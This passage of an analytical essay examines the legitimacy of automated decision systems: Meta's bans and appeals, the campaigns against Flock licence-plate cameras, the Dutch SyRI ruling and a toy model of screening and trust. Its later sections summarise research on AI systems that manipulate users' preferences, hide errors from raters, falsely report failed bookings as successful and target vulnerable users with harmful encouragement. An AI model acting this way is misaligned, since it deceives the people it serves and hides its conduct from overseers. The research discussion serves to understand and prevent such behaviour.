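Most publicised cases look like malfunctions, but Jasmine Ault's case in Toronto is harder to classify. In September 2026 Meta shut down her 20-year-old Facebook account and her Instagram accounts. According to SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), which draws on Canadian news reports, Meta closed her case within minutes of her appeal and never told her which rule her Facebook account had broken. She could reach only chatbots, and even if the ban was correct, she had no way of knowing it.

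When platforms give no reasons for a removal, users also supply their own explanations. In October 2026 Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement against President Trump, and later apologised. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *Metas Willkür unterworfen* that critics accuse Meta of censorship because its bans often hit queer and progressive accounts. A classifier that flags words like "gay" too readily could unintentionally produce part of that pattern, but users who get no reasons can't tell whether the bans are deliberate.

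The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users more rights. It requires platforms to give reasons for their decisions and provides ways to challenge them (Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin, *There is literally zero funding*, 2026). If a platform rejects an internal appeal, the user can take the dispute to a certified outside body. The platform usually pays most of the cost but doesn't have to follow the body's decision, according to InternetUA's *Ваш акаунт в Instagram можуть заблокувати без пояснень* (2026). The user can still go to court.

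In 2025 the German regulator received just over 2,000 complaints under the act and opened 26 proceedings. The most common complaints were about platforms restricting accounts or services without adequate reasons. Meta alone was making hundreds of thousands of mistakes a day worldwide that autumn, so the German total is a poor measure of how many people have a grievance. Most of these people probably get their posts back through the platform, don't know about the regulator or decide that a deleted comment isn't worth the trouble.

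### What the Oversight Board can change

Meta's Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts that the company created to review its moderation, is somewhat like a court. It can order Meta to restore a particular post, but its broader recommendations aren't binding. By the end of 2025, Meta had responded to 326 recommendations and committed to implementing 80% of them or "exploring the feasibility" of doing so. That 80% may therefore include recommendations that Meta never implements.

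Some of the Oversight Board's recommendations have improved how Meta applies its rules. Following the board's guidance, Meta gave users more specific notices when it removed posts after formal reports from governments. *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* (Bell, 2026) reports that the board's first decision on how Meta disables accounts, published in June 2026, raised "due process concerns". The board also criticised Meta Verified, a paid service that promises round-the-clock support but gives banned users no effective way to regain access. If Meta acts on these criticisms, someone in Ault's position might at least learn what she had done wrong.

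It is much less clear whether such a board makes people accept the rules themselves. In the Twitter survey, people who placed more value on speaking freely were slightly more likely to reoffend, a link about as strong as the one between fairness and reoffending. Katsaros and colleagues doubt that a platform could do much to change those values. A well-reasoned ruling might persuade some of these users that a rule is justified, but nobody seems to have tested whether the board's rulings do.

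An appeal can fix a wrong decision without fixing the rule behind it, as a case in *Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) illustrates. Facebook once suspended the account of Lance Brown Eyes under a policy that required people to use their real names. Lance Brown Eyes is his real name, so a competent appeal could have restored his account without changing the policy. The same appeal would not have helped a woman who used a false name to hide from a violent ex-husband, because the decision against her would have been correct under the policy. The Oversight Board could recommend an exception for people like her, but Meta would decide whether to make one.

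## How public opposition ends the use of a system

Someone who objects to one of Facebook's rules can appeal, complain or leave. Residents who object to a system their city pays for can also press officials to switch it off. In 2026, residents did this in hundreds of American cities and counties that used licence-plate cameras, nearly all made by Flock Safety, an Atlanta company.

### What the cameras do

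A Flock camera sits on a roadside pole and photographs passing vehicles. It records each vehicle's licence plate and appearance, and the place and time. The software compares every plate with a *hot list* of wanted vehicles and alerts police to a match. Officers can also search the stored records to see where a car has been, often including records from other towns' cameras.

Unlike an alert, which needs only the hot list, a search requires stored records of people nobody suspected at the time. Flock's network has more than 120,000 cameras and scans over 20 billion vehicles a month, according to a letter from Senator Josh Hawley described in *Flock is going from the center of the surveillance debate* (Gioino, 2026).

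Flock told Fortune that its cameras had helped close roughly a million investigations and find about 10,000 missing people in a year. It is unclear how many of these cases police would have solved anyway. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) gives firmer figures. Over two months in 2025, alerts from cameras inside Los Angeles police cars led to the recovery of 337 stolen vehicles and to 74 arrests, most of them for taking cars. Many of the officials who later gave up their cameras said they had found them useful.

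### From a complaint to a cancellation

In Pflugerville, Texas, a resident named Sam Aly filed a public records request about the city's cameras. The records showed that hundreds of outside agencies had searched the city's data a total of 1.6 million times, according to *Pflugerville Kills Flock Camera Deal After 1.6 Million Outside Searches Surface* (Petrovich, 2026). The city manager had staff cover the lenses, and in late August the council voted unanimously to cancel the camera contract.

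Aly could find this out because the software logs every search. In Savannah, Georgia, six police employees lost their jobs over improper searches that Flock's own audit tool identified. Logs are a safeguard, but they also give people who vaguely suspect misuse a number or a name to take to a council meeting. Better oversight may therefore produce more scandals at first, even if misuse is falling.

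Exposure takes longer when officials never had to defend the system in public. The digital rights group EFF (2025) describes vendors getting contracts onto consent agendas, where a council approves routine items as a batch. Smalley (2026) reports in *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* that a Texas state agency had secretly spent $30 million on Flock cameras, using money from a tax on car insurance.

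Opponents then have to find one another. Volunteers had already mapped more than 135,000 plate readers on a site called DeFlock, so anyone could look up the nearest one. Early campaigns drew on fears that federal agents were using local data to deport people, and they succeeded in liberal college towns such as Cambridge, Massachusetts, according to Michigan Public (2026). By the summer, conservative towns were cancelling too.

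A few opponents were sometimes enough to end a contract. Commissioners in Davidson County, North Carolina, ended theirs after 14 people spoke against the cameras at a hearing. This example comes from a database kept by the Institute for Justice (2026), a law firm that is suing two cities over such cameras. Giving in also cost little money. Tempe, Arizona, had an $80,000 contract, which is small for a city and much easier to abandon than a payment system that thousands of claimants depend on.

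A sheriff or police chief can often cancel a contract without a vote, and when a contract expires, officials have to make a decision they might otherwise put off. Support from police and crime victims slows cancellation. In Columbus, Ohio, the council approved Flock license plate readers in December 2024, and the city paused them in September 2026 after a police officer was accused of misusing the system. Focal News' *Columbus City Council Closes Door on Flock License Plate Reader Contract* (2026) reports that on 2 December the council president announced that a majority would not support renewal. The mayor still thinks the technology is valuable and may want it back after an independent audit.

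One cancellation can also lead to others. Richmond, Virginia, decided not to renew partly because the tool was "less useful" once other local governments had left. Suppose a police department values its own cameras at 40 and its neighbours' at 60, and puts the combined burden of the contract and the political trouble at 70. It will stay while everyone shares, but leave once more than half of its neighbours' cameras are gone. Its departure then makes the network less valuable to the departments that remain.

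The cameras may keep running even after a vote. *Flock Won't Take No For An Answer* (Hughes, 2026) describes police departments unplugging or removing cameras themselves because Flock had ignored requests to take them down. The police oversight board in Berkeley, California, reports that police in Eugene, Oregon, learned from a member of the public that Flock had reactivated a camera they had ordered it to shut off (Berkeley PAB, 2026).

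### How many places have stopped

The published counts differ widely, mostly because they cover different periods and different kinds of decisions. ABC News' *Flock cameras trigger nationwide backlash over privacy concerns, police abuse* (2026) cites Politico's figure of more than 50. TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026) gives much higher figures from Secure Justice, an anti-surveillance group that publishes its method on its *Flock Termination Tracker*.

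| Who counted | What they counted | Period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico | Cities and counties that cancelled or switched off cameras of any make | 2026, to early August | Over 50 |
| Secure Justice | Flock contracts that customers ended, suspended or did not renew | 2021 to late August 2026 | 214, of which 165 in 2026 and 90 in August |
| Institute for Justice | Cancelled contracts for cameras of any make, leaving out pauses and changes of vendor | January 2025 to 22 October 2026 | 284 |

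If Secure Justice counted 165 in 2026 and 90 of those in August, it had counted 75 by the end of July. That is fairly close to Politico's "over 50", especially as Secure Justice includes suspended contracts. Politico stopped counting as the surge began. The Washington Examiner's *Flock sees controversial camera contracts canceled in 23 states* (2026) gives a still lower figure, about 23, which covers only city council votes.

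These totals overstate the number of separate decisions. Five of the Institute for Justice's September entries are Wisconsin agencies that issued one joint statement. Others resulted from orders by two Republican-led states. On 28 August, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas barred state agencies from paying for Flock cameras, and three days later Florida's transportation department banned all plate readers from state highways. Four Florida counties then cancelled together.

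Vandals have damaged Flock cameras in at least 36 states, in some cases sawing them down or shooting them, according to NPR reporting cited by ABC News. The sheriff of St. Louis County, Minnesota, decided not to renew the contract after thieves took half the county's cameras. Vandalism and theft can end a deployment by making it too expensive, but they are weak evidence of what most residents want, since a few people can do the damage.

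Public opposition continued through the autumn. Alexandria, Virginia, cancelled its Flock contract in late October (Belmore, 2026, *Alexandria cancels Flock contract; license plate cameras go dark Friday*). San Diego's council then voted unanimously to shut off the city's 500 license plate cameras, according to the campaign site DeFlock The USA (2026, *San Diego Pulls the Plug on 500 License Plate Cameras*). On 2 December, Flock announced that it was cutting 28% of its staff after slower growth (DiRienzo, 2026, *Flock lays off 28% of staff, announces anti-abuse camera tech*).

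Flock's growth has slowed, but its business has not collapsed. More than 5,000 communities use its products, so 284 cancellations would be less than 6% of them. Flock said in August that new city partnerships were outpacing nonrenewals by about ten to one, though it would not say how many it had gained. *Cities Are Rethinking Flock Cameras* (Lee, 2026) reports that some cities, such as Dunwoody, Georgia, have considered the controversy and kept their cameras.

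### What people objected to

Misuse by officers was the simplest complaint. A Washington Post investigation in August found more than 50 officers accused by authorities or others of misusing plate readers, some to track former partners. In one case, authorities allege that a Kentucky officer looked up his ex-girlfriend more than 2,000 times. Such searches break the rules, so the complaint is about poor control of the system rather than its correct use. But better cameras would make the misuse worse, because they would give stalkers more accurate records too.

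Errors also drew attention, and the best-known figure is often misreported. The Los Angeles inspector general found 161 alerts in two months for which officers confirmed that the plate matched the hot list, but further investigation showed that the car was not stolen. 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* reported this as 161 innocent people being pulled over. Smalley wrote that the police had investigated 161 car owners whose vehicles Flock had mistakenly flagged.

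The inspector general counted alerts, not owners or stops. The alerts came from cameras that another company, Axon, had installed in police cars, and those cameras had read the plates correctly. The inspector general suggests that out-of-date records were a cause, for example when an owner has recovered a car but its plate is still on the list.

This is still a bad result, with about one false alarm for every two stolen cars recovered, although the department's records are too poor to calculate an exact rate. Officers who think a car is stolen may order the driver out at gunpoint. That happened to Amber Newell in Wisconsin, after Milwaukee police failed to remove an old alert linking her vehicle to a homicide. Flock says people report fewer than nine errors per million alerts. That may be true of its cameras, but if the figure leaves out errors caused by outdated lists, it doesn't count cases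 like Newell's.

The Los Angeles police let their agreement with Flock lapse and stopped using 138 pole cameras the day after the date on the inspector general's review, according to Biometric Update's *LAPD’s withdrawal from Flock exposes deeper failures in camera oversight*. They wanted clearer terms on privacy, data ownership and access by outside agencies. Those are good reasons, but ending the agreement did not address the 161 alerts, none of which came from a Flock camera.

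Data sharing is harder to classify. Illinois's secretary of state found that Flock had broken state law by giving federal border officers access to the state's data. But letting agencies search one another's cameras is much of what Flock sells. Cave Creek, Arizona, objected to this sharing because it could not guarantee residents' privacy once their data had left town. Strict compliance with the law would resolve Illinois's complaint but not Cave Creek's.

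Finally, some people objected to tracking itself. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, said that a drive to a shop in St. Augustine was "none of the government's damn business". *Flock is out* (Aleksey, 2026) reports that Albany, California, let its Flock contract expire and also rejected a smaller one with Motorola. Englewood, Colorado, cancelled Flock and turned down cameras from Axon. Both cities rejected a second vendor, so they were objecting to more than Flock's conduct, although they may still have been worried about misuse by their own officers.

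Only this last objection is clearly a reaction to the system working as intended. New Hampshire's law shows how to address it while keeping alerts. Police there may check plates against a hot list but must delete non-matching plates within three minutes. Breached.company (2026) prefers this rule to cancelling contracts because it leaves no database of people's movements.

Tempe's monthly audits had found no misuse of its police cameras, and its mayor agreed that they helped police. He shut them down anyway, saying that "the risk of misuse is too great". If the audits were right, the city lost confidence in a system its own officers had used correctly, largely because of what officers had done elsewhere. Departments that buy the same product share its reputation, so a department that uses it properly is only partly protected from the effects of misuse by others.

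The available records don't show how much each objection contributed. Many officials cited only "privacy concerns", which could mean any of these objections. Others had unrelated reasons. Salida, Colorado, for example, cancelled over a lack of results. The clearest statements are about trust itself. The police chief in Martinsville, Virginia, said that "we just can't convince the public to trust the Flock system", but this was his impression, and neither he nor most of the other officials seem to have surveyed the public.

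### Whether new safeguards slowed the cancellations

Stateline's *Flock Safety tightens safeguards as states, cities question surveillance network* (2026) describes new protections that Flock announced in August. The company now recommends keeping data for seven days instead of 30. A town can let outside agencies search its cameras for some offences but not others, such as immigration violations. By the end of the year, officers must attach a case code to each search except in emergencies, and every police customer must use the tool that looks for suspicious searches.

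Cancellations rose through September. The Institute for Justice's database lists about 15 in July, 62 in August, at least 89 in September and 30 in the first 22 days of October. The daily pace roughly halved in October, perhaps because the most reluctant customers had already left or because the database did not yet include some cases.

Despite these figures, the safeguards may have had some effect, since the orders in Texas and Florida came soon after them and there might have been even more cancellations without the safeguards. But there are good reasons to expect a small effect. Existing customers could keep their old retention periods, and some of the rules were not yet compulsory. Barnstable, Massachusetts, considered new safeguards but cancelled because they "fell short".

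The shorter retention period also has a limited effect, because Flock said that about 90% of searches already happened within a week of the data's collection, according to the ACLU of Maine. Police therefore lose little, but an officer can still look up where his ex-partner drove last night. Punishing customers for abuse might have reassured people more, but Flock's chief executive said in October that the company had never dropped one for that reason (Constantin, 2026, *Flock’s CEO says it has never dropped a police customer over abuse*).

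The safeguards mainly addressed misuse and sharing, and offered almost nothing to people who didn't want the police to record every trip in the first place.

### Ending a system by law

A council that cancels a contract can sign another one next year. Courts and legislatures can keep a system out of use for longer, as two European examples show.

SyRI was a Dutch system that let public bodies combine up to 17 categories of data, including people's work, taxes, property, benefits and debts, to identify people at higher risk of committing fraud. Agencies used it in poor neighbourhoods, and the people it scored were not automatically told. Civil liberties groups sued the state, joined by two writers and a trade union federation. On 5 February 2020, the district court in The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights.

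The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state could use new technology for it. But the state had kept the risk model secret, arguing that people would otherwise adapt their behavior to it, so neither the court nor the people affected could check how it worked or whether it discriminated. The court concluded that the law did not balance fraud control and privacy fairly, and it could do so without finding that SyRI had wrongly flagged anyone.

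The government did not appeal, and SyRI ended. But the judgment did not rule out a similar system with better safeguards, and in 2024 the Dutch senate approved a broader data-sharing law that critics call "Super SyRI".

Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or on an assessment of their personality traits. The ban applies even if the predictions are perfectly accurate and the model is published.

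The word "solely" narrows the ban. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime. The ban also generally doesn't cover predictions about places, so it would affect a system like Chicago's list of likely shooters much more than PredPol's maps. A police department might try to defend such a list by citing the arrest records behind it.

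The SyRI campaigners had to find a particular system, recruit plaintiffs and win in court, whereas the EU's ban applies in every member state without anyone first having to expose a case. But the ban covers only the practices that legislators thought of and could agree on.

### Harm or visibility

The Dutch childcare scandal harmed each family far more than a license plate reader harms nearly any driver, yet it went on for years before the government resigned over it. Parents could see their own debts, but not that thousands of others had debts for the same reason. Flock's opponents, by contrast, could point to a camera on a pole and a log of who had used it.

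SyRI was nearly invisible to the people it scored, but it had a name and its own legislation, so campaigners knew what to sue over. The tax authority's childcare model had no such public profile and outlasted SyRI, though it harmed many more people. Amsterdam's Smart Check is an exception, because the city tested it openly and cancelled it before it could do much harm.

This suggests that opposition depends on visibility at least as much as on harm. Seeing the equipment is not enough, however. Flock's cameras were on poles for most of the nine years between its launch and the revolt, but people learned who was searching the data and why only in 2025 and 2026.

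The comparison is also weak because the affected populations had very different amounts of political power. Plate readers record nearly everyone who drives, including people in wealthy and conservative towns whose votes a sheriff needs. Fraud screens mostly affect people who are short of money and may be afraid to attract attention. Flock's cameras might have met the same resistance even if they had been harder to see, and SyRI might not have been stopped any sooner even if there had been a sign outside every house it scored.

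If visibility matters this much, an operator who only wants to avoid a backlash has the unattractive option of moving the cameras from poles into patrol cars, where few people will notice them. Los Angeles already has about 1,500 cameras in patrol cars.

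## How legitimacy could be built into an objective or into institutions

Moving a camera from a pole into a patrol car reduces complaints but not surveillance. An operator who wanted to keep people's trust by intruding on them less would have to build that aim into either the software's objective or the institutions that control it. A small model shows why software that optimises only its current results is unlikely to intrude less on its own.

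### A toy model of screening and trust

This model is only an illustration, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. An agency decides how intensively to screen people, from q = 0 (not at all) to q = 1 (everyone, as thoroughly as it can). Trust, T, is the share of people who cooperate, for instance by reporting honestly. It changes from one period to the next:

T′ = T + ρ(1 − T) − δw(q)

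Here ρ is the rate at which lost trust recovers, w(q) is the amount of wrongful intrusion on a scale from 0 to 1, and δ is how much that intrusion reduces trust. Let w = q², and let h = 2q − q² be the share of fraud that the screen could detect if everyone cooperated. These curves assume that the agency starts with the most suspicious cases, so its later checks find less fraud and bother more honest people than its first ones. Because detection depends on cooperation, the agency's actual yield is h × T.

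If q stays the same, trust settles where recovery balances loss, at T = 1 − (δ/ρ)w. With δ/ρ = 0.8, the results are:

| Screening | Detection (h) | Intrusion (w) | Long-run trust (T) | Yield (h × T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full (q = 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Half (q = 0.5) | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Half screening catches three times as much fraud in the long run. (The best value of q is about 0.55, but the yield there is barely higher.)

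A system that optimises each period separately will still choose full screening. At any level of trust, the current period's yield is highest when detection is highest, and the damage to trust appears only in the next period. The system then makes the same choice again at the lower level of trust.

If people minded less (a lower δ) or forgave faster (a higher ρ), so that δ/ρ fell below about 0.31, full screening would beat half screening. An agency has to measure both to know which policy is better, and the evidence on how people withdraw from policing and benefits is too thin to estimate either.

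### Planning further ahead

The obvious fix is to make the system maximise its total yield over many periods. Suppose ρ = 0.25 and δ = 0.2, and everyone trusts the agency at the start. Full screening has a higher total yield than half screening after four periods (2.99 compared with 2.81), but a lower one after five. If trust fell and recovered ten times more slowly, full screening would stay ahead for 43 periods. If each period were a month, that would be more than three and a half years, so a manager with annual targets would never see the benefit of half screening.

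The agency would also have to measure cooperation for that long and separate its own effect from that of other events. The Dutch opinion polls show how hard that is.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example from online recommendations. Clickbait gets more engagement now but makes users lose faith in the system's recommendations. A system that optimizes only one step ahead always picks clickbait, while one with a longer horizon avoids it. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

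But a longer horizon also makes it possible and worthwhile for a system to change what people want. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can expose a man named Bob to conspiracy theories. He hates the first exposure, which scores −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he values each later one at +100. Over three steps, the system gets more total reward by converting him. They prove, for a simple class of cases, that if changing a person permanently raises the average reward by enough, a system with a long enough horizon will always have an incentive to do it.

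The longer horizon works in the toy model because screening less is the only way to preserve trust. A real agency has other ways, because it writes the letters, employs a press office and controls much of what people find out.

Keeping the system short-sighted doesn't reliably prevent this kind of influence either. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied a simulated news recommender scored on how well it predicted clicks. It could improve its score by predicting better or by making its audience easier to predict. In their simplest tests, short-sighted learners almost never exploited this kind of opportunity.

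The researchers then added an outer loop that trained several learners in parallel and periodically replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. This selection favours any learner that has made its own future task easier, even if nobody intended it. With the outer loop, the recommender's accuracy rose faster, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. Krueger and colleagues tried rotating learners through separate copies of the environment so that none could benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in the simple tests but not in the simulated recommender.

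An agency could create an outer loop by accident. Suppose it trains its fraud model on each month's results but once a year keeps whichever version has the highest average trust among claimants. If 600 claimants have a trust score of 0.8 and 400 have a score of 0.3, the average is 0.6. A version that drives away 300 of the low-scoring claimants raises the average to 0.73, even though no claimant's trust has increased.

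### Charging for lost trust

The objective can penalise the system immediately for the trust it uses up, so that it doesn't need to look further ahead. Suppose the system in the toy model maximises hT − λw in each period, where λ is the weight on intrusion. It then chooses q = T/(T + λ), and with λ = 0.8 it settles at half screening.

The price doesn't have to be exact. The long-run yield is still 0.59 at half that price and 0.53 at double. This is encouraging because no agency could know the right price precisely.

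The best-developed version of this idea concerns changes in people's preferences rather than their trust. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated a recommender that planned over a long horizon. Without a penalty for shifting preferences, it pulled users away from their original tastes towards ones that produced more engagement. With the penalty, its engagement score fell about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, but its score judged by users' original preferences rose from −0.08 to 6.21.

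To calculate such a penalty, a designer has to know how people would have changed without the system. Carroll and colleagues used a recommender that picks content at random as a rough stand-in. A benefits agency would need to estimate how much people would trust it if it had screened nobody, and it has no unscreened group to observe unless it deliberately creates one.

The designer also needs a model of how people react, and errors in that model can make a system look better than it is. The researchers scored the recommenders on a combination of engagement and the two measures of unwanted change. The unpenalised recommender's true score was 6.33, but a model of users learned from past behaviour estimated it at 8.91. The learned model still ranked the penalised recommender higher but understated the difference. An agency relying on such a model could easily set its penalty too low.

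The researchers simulated all the users and chose a setting in which manipulation would benefit the recommender. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a penalty can work, but little evidence of how often real recommenders need one.

### Capping wrongful intrusions

A cap on w is simpler because nobody needs to estimate trust. If the agency must keep w at or below 0.25, the toy system has to stop at half screening.

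The agency does need to count wrongful intrusions, which means finding out which of the people it checked were honest and deciding what counts as a check. It could evade a limit by defining checks narrowly. Under a cap on fraud investigations, for example, the DWP might not count its Targeted Case Reviews.

A cap on the total also allows the same honest people to be checked every year. A limit for each person, such as one needless check in three years, would better protect a claimant whose irregular income always looks suspicious. However, a few people would learn that they are temporarily safe from checks, so the agency would probably need an exception for strong new evidence.

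Someone has to choose the number. Forbidding the agency to reduce trust at all, the most principled-sounding choice, doesn't work because it permits only a q of zero in the toy model. Carroll and colleagues found the same problem in a 2024 paper. When they forbade a system to alter how a person's preferences would naturally develop, doing nothing was the only permitted policy in most of their examples. They also tried allowing influence whenever every version of the person, before and after the change, would prefer it to inaction. That can still leave inaction as the only option, because Bob the sceptic and Bob the believer will never agree. Of the eight objectives they compared, each either encouraged some undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical.

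### When hiding works as well as stopping

In the toy model, the agency loses δw of trust in each period. It can reduce this loss by intruding less, which lowers w, or by making each intrusion damage trust less, which lowers δ. The easiest way to lower δ is to keep people from finding out about the intrusions.

Suppose that a hidden intrusion costs no trust. Then hiding half of them halves δ, and the results are:

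| Policy | Intrusion (w) | Long-run trust (T) | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full screening, all visible | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Half screening, all visible | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Full screening, half hidden | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Full screening, three-quarters hidden | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

An agency that does half screening openly and one that does full screening but hides three-quarters of it are trusted equally, so a survey of trust would not reveal that the secretive agency intrudes four times as much. The secretive agency also catches a third more fraud than any open policy could. A system told to maximise long-run yield, or to avoid losing measured trust, will therefore hide its intrusions if it can.

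Persuasion has the same effect and, like Facebook's message about its fair procedures, doesn't require changing the procedures. In the model, reassurance that makes trust recover four times faster has as much effect as hiding three-quarters of the intrusions.

The main problem with making *perceived legitimacy* the target is that an optimiser scores equally well by deserving trust, hiding reasons to withhold it, or talking people round, and it will use whichever is easiest. Exposure might eventually make concealment backfire, but that can take years, as it did with Flock's cameras, and few managers plan that far ahead or train software that does.

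*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses the same problem in AI systems that learn from human ratings. In its example, an assistant installs software for a user and can redirect error messages away from the screen. If the user takes seeing no errors as a good sign, training rewards the assistant for hiding them.

Lang and colleagues distinguish G, how well the work actually went, from G_obs, how well the rater believes it went based on what the rater could see. Training on ratings maximises the average of G_obs. They prove that if this produces a system worse than the best one available, and the same events always look the same to the rater, then the system must be doing at least one of two things. It may be leading raters to overestimate its work more than the best system would, which they call *deceptive inflation*. Or it may be sacrificing real performance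 to make a good impression, which they call *overjustification*. An agency would be overjustifying if it answered every complaint with a ten-page letter, using staff who could have been reviewing the decisions.

The gap between G and G_obs disappears if raters know exactly how the system behaves and reason perfectly about it. The researchers acknowledge that no one meets these conditions. Still, the result gives a precise reason to let outsiders examine a system, because people who know how it behaves depend less on what the operator chooses to show them.

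Experiments with language models have produced this kind of concealment. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on approval from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket with a tool that always failed, and the user couldn't see the failure. Users tended to disapprove when the model admitted the error. During training, the model began telling them the booking had succeeded, or discouraging them from making the trip.

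In another setting, users asked a therapy chatbot about harmful urges. Only users whose descriptions suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot rewarded it for encouraging those urges. Even when these users made up just 2% of the total, the model learned to identify them and encourage their urges while giving everyone else suitable advice.

Extra safety training made little difference to the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter bad conversations out of the training data worked somewhat better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The researchers chose settings where they expected trouble and simulated all the users, so their results don't show how common such behaviour is in products.

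The 2% result is the most worrying for a public agency. A system rewarded for average trust could treat most people gently and concentrate its checks on the few least likely to complain or be believed, and the average would hardly change.

A penalty or cap on intrusions is safer than one on lost trust, because a check still counts when it is hidden from the claimant. Someone the operator doesn't control has to do the counting, or the operator will have an incentive to leave checks out of the case files. Surveys of trust can still warn an agency that something is wrong, but they stop being useful for that once the agency uses the results to choose its software or pay its managers.

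### Rules that people can recognise, learn and challenge

Objectives leave open who sets the cap and who checks the count. Abiri proposes three principles for the institutions around an AI system.

*Integration* means important rules come from bodies that people already accept as speaking for them, such as a legislature or a regulator, through procedures the public can take part in. *Familiarity* means people can learn how the system treats them from a plain-language rulebook with stable terms and a record of changes and the reasons for them. Under Abiri's test, ordinary people must be able to find the rules and predict the results well enough to act. Under the test for *contestation*, someone affected by a decision must be able to see how to challenge it and get a prompt, impartial review with an explanation and a remedy. Successful challenges should also change the rule.

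A system can fail on one principle without failing on the others, which makes the principles useful for diagnosis. Robodebt failed on integration because the proposal to Cabinet left out income averaging. The Dutch childcare rule did better on integration because it rested on a statute and court rulings, but it failed on contestation. It also failed on familiarity, because parents couldn't learn from the statute what a missing receipt would cost them.

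Abiri distinguishes the outward forms of law, such as published rules and consistent procedures, from real public authorship. The forms alone can be persuasive. He cites a study by Fu, Xu and Zhang in which Chinese respondents saw policies, even online censorship, as more legitimate when they followed legal form, despite the lack of rights guarantees or independent courts. Signs of fair treatment had a larger effect.

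An operator can publish a rulebook, appoint a review board and hold consultations without giving up any control, which Abiri calls "legitimacy-washing". This is an institutional form of the concealment problem. As safeguards, he proposes reviewers whom the operator can't refuse access to the records, a public register of appeals and their outcomes, and a duty to respond to what people say. The register is probably the most useful, because people could see within a year if appeals never changed a decision or a rule. However, Abiri's three principles rest on political and legal theory, and he does not test them together.

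### Getting people to accept a decision they dislike

One part of the package has experimental support. Political scientists use the term *losers' consent* for the willingness of people who didn't get their way to accept a decision as legitimate. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Ravi et al., 2026) tested whether hearing from others could increase it.

The researchers recruited 181 American online workers to vote on three proposals: a $30 minimum wage, using race and gender in hiring to combat inequality, and giving priority to domestic applicants. About half first spent 45 minutes telling an AI interviewer about their lives and views. Separately, the researchers randomly chose about half to explore a chart of other participants, with recordings of those people describing relevant experiences. Everyone was then told that each decision had gone against them.

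The chart raised trust in the outcome by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of the decision by 0.77, which are large effects. It raised willingness to abide by the decision by 0.34, though this estimate narrowly missed statistical significance. People's support for the policies hardly changed, so being persuaded by the recordings doesn't explain why they accepted the results.

The interview raised people's sense of being heard by 0.51 but had no clear effect on trust. It also seems to have weakened the chart's effect, since the chart raised trust by only about 0.18 among people who had done the interview. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these participants felt more invested and so reacted worse to losing. If that is right, an agency that asks people for their stories and then decides against them may get less credit for listening than Tyler's theory predicts.

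Participants who didn't see the chart got little more than the result and a brief justification, so the experiment compares a detailed explanation with almost none. With only 42 to 48 people in each of the four groups, the exact effect sizes are also uncertain.

The researchers had staged every result. They selected which profiles each person saw so that average support matched an outcome they had chosen in advance. Supporters of the higher minimum wage saw a crowd that mostly opposed it, and opponents saw a crowd that mostly supported it. The recordings in the profiles were genuine. In a follow-up interview, one participant recalled correctly suspecting that the percentages weren't real, then being reassured by hearing their own recording among the profiles.

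Staging the decision was a reasonable way to make sure that everyone lost, but it means the study measured how much a well-designed display can raise perceived legitimacy when the decision behind it is fictitious. A council could use the same display to present an honest vote or a rigged one, and this experiment gives no reason to think that people would notice the difference.

### Advice or a veto

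People who can stop a system are better protected against a persuasive display than people who can only comment on it. Amsterdam's Participation Council was advisory, so when it asked the city to abandon Smart Check, the city could lawfully continue.

Advice is easy to obtain and can still be valuable. In terms of the toy model, a council of claimants can warn an agency that δ is higher than it thinks before the agency loses any trust finding out. But the agency decides what to do with the warning, and the pressure to ignore it is greatest when the expected savings are large.

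Members with a veto can refuse to approve a system until they have seen its error rates and the records behind them. The operator then has to offer something they prefer to the current arrangement. This makes concealment harder, though the operator still has a reason to mislead the members.

The drawback is that a veto protects whatever already exists. In Amsterdam, it would have kept the caseworkers' biased process in place even if Smart Check had worked. Each added veto also makes approval less likely. If five groups each independently approve 80% of proposals, only about a third will pass. This resembles the rule that every version of Bob must agree, and it tends to have the same result.

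It is also unclear whose consent should count. The checks burden claimants, but taxpayers pay for fraud, and a council of claimants with an unlimited veto could refuse every check. Plate readers are an easier case because most of the drivers they record also pay for them.

A delaying veto seems the best compromise for most new screening systems. The council could halt a deployment until elected officials publicly voted to override the veto and gave written reasons. Officials would keep the final say but could no longer proceed quietly, and the delay would usually do little harm because the old process would still be running. For particularly intrusive powers, such as unannounced home visits, a full veto may be worth the risk of deadlock.

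A city with several district councils could test this by randomly giving some of them a delaying veto and others an advisory role, then comparing how many eligible residents apply for help and how many honest applicants the city investigates. The second figure matters because a council with real power might win people's trust without improving the screening.

### A reply as a policy

Language models face a similar choice whenever they decide whether to answer a question. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, *Claude's Constitution*, in which it asks Claude to treat a reply as a policy towards everyone who might plausibly send the same message.

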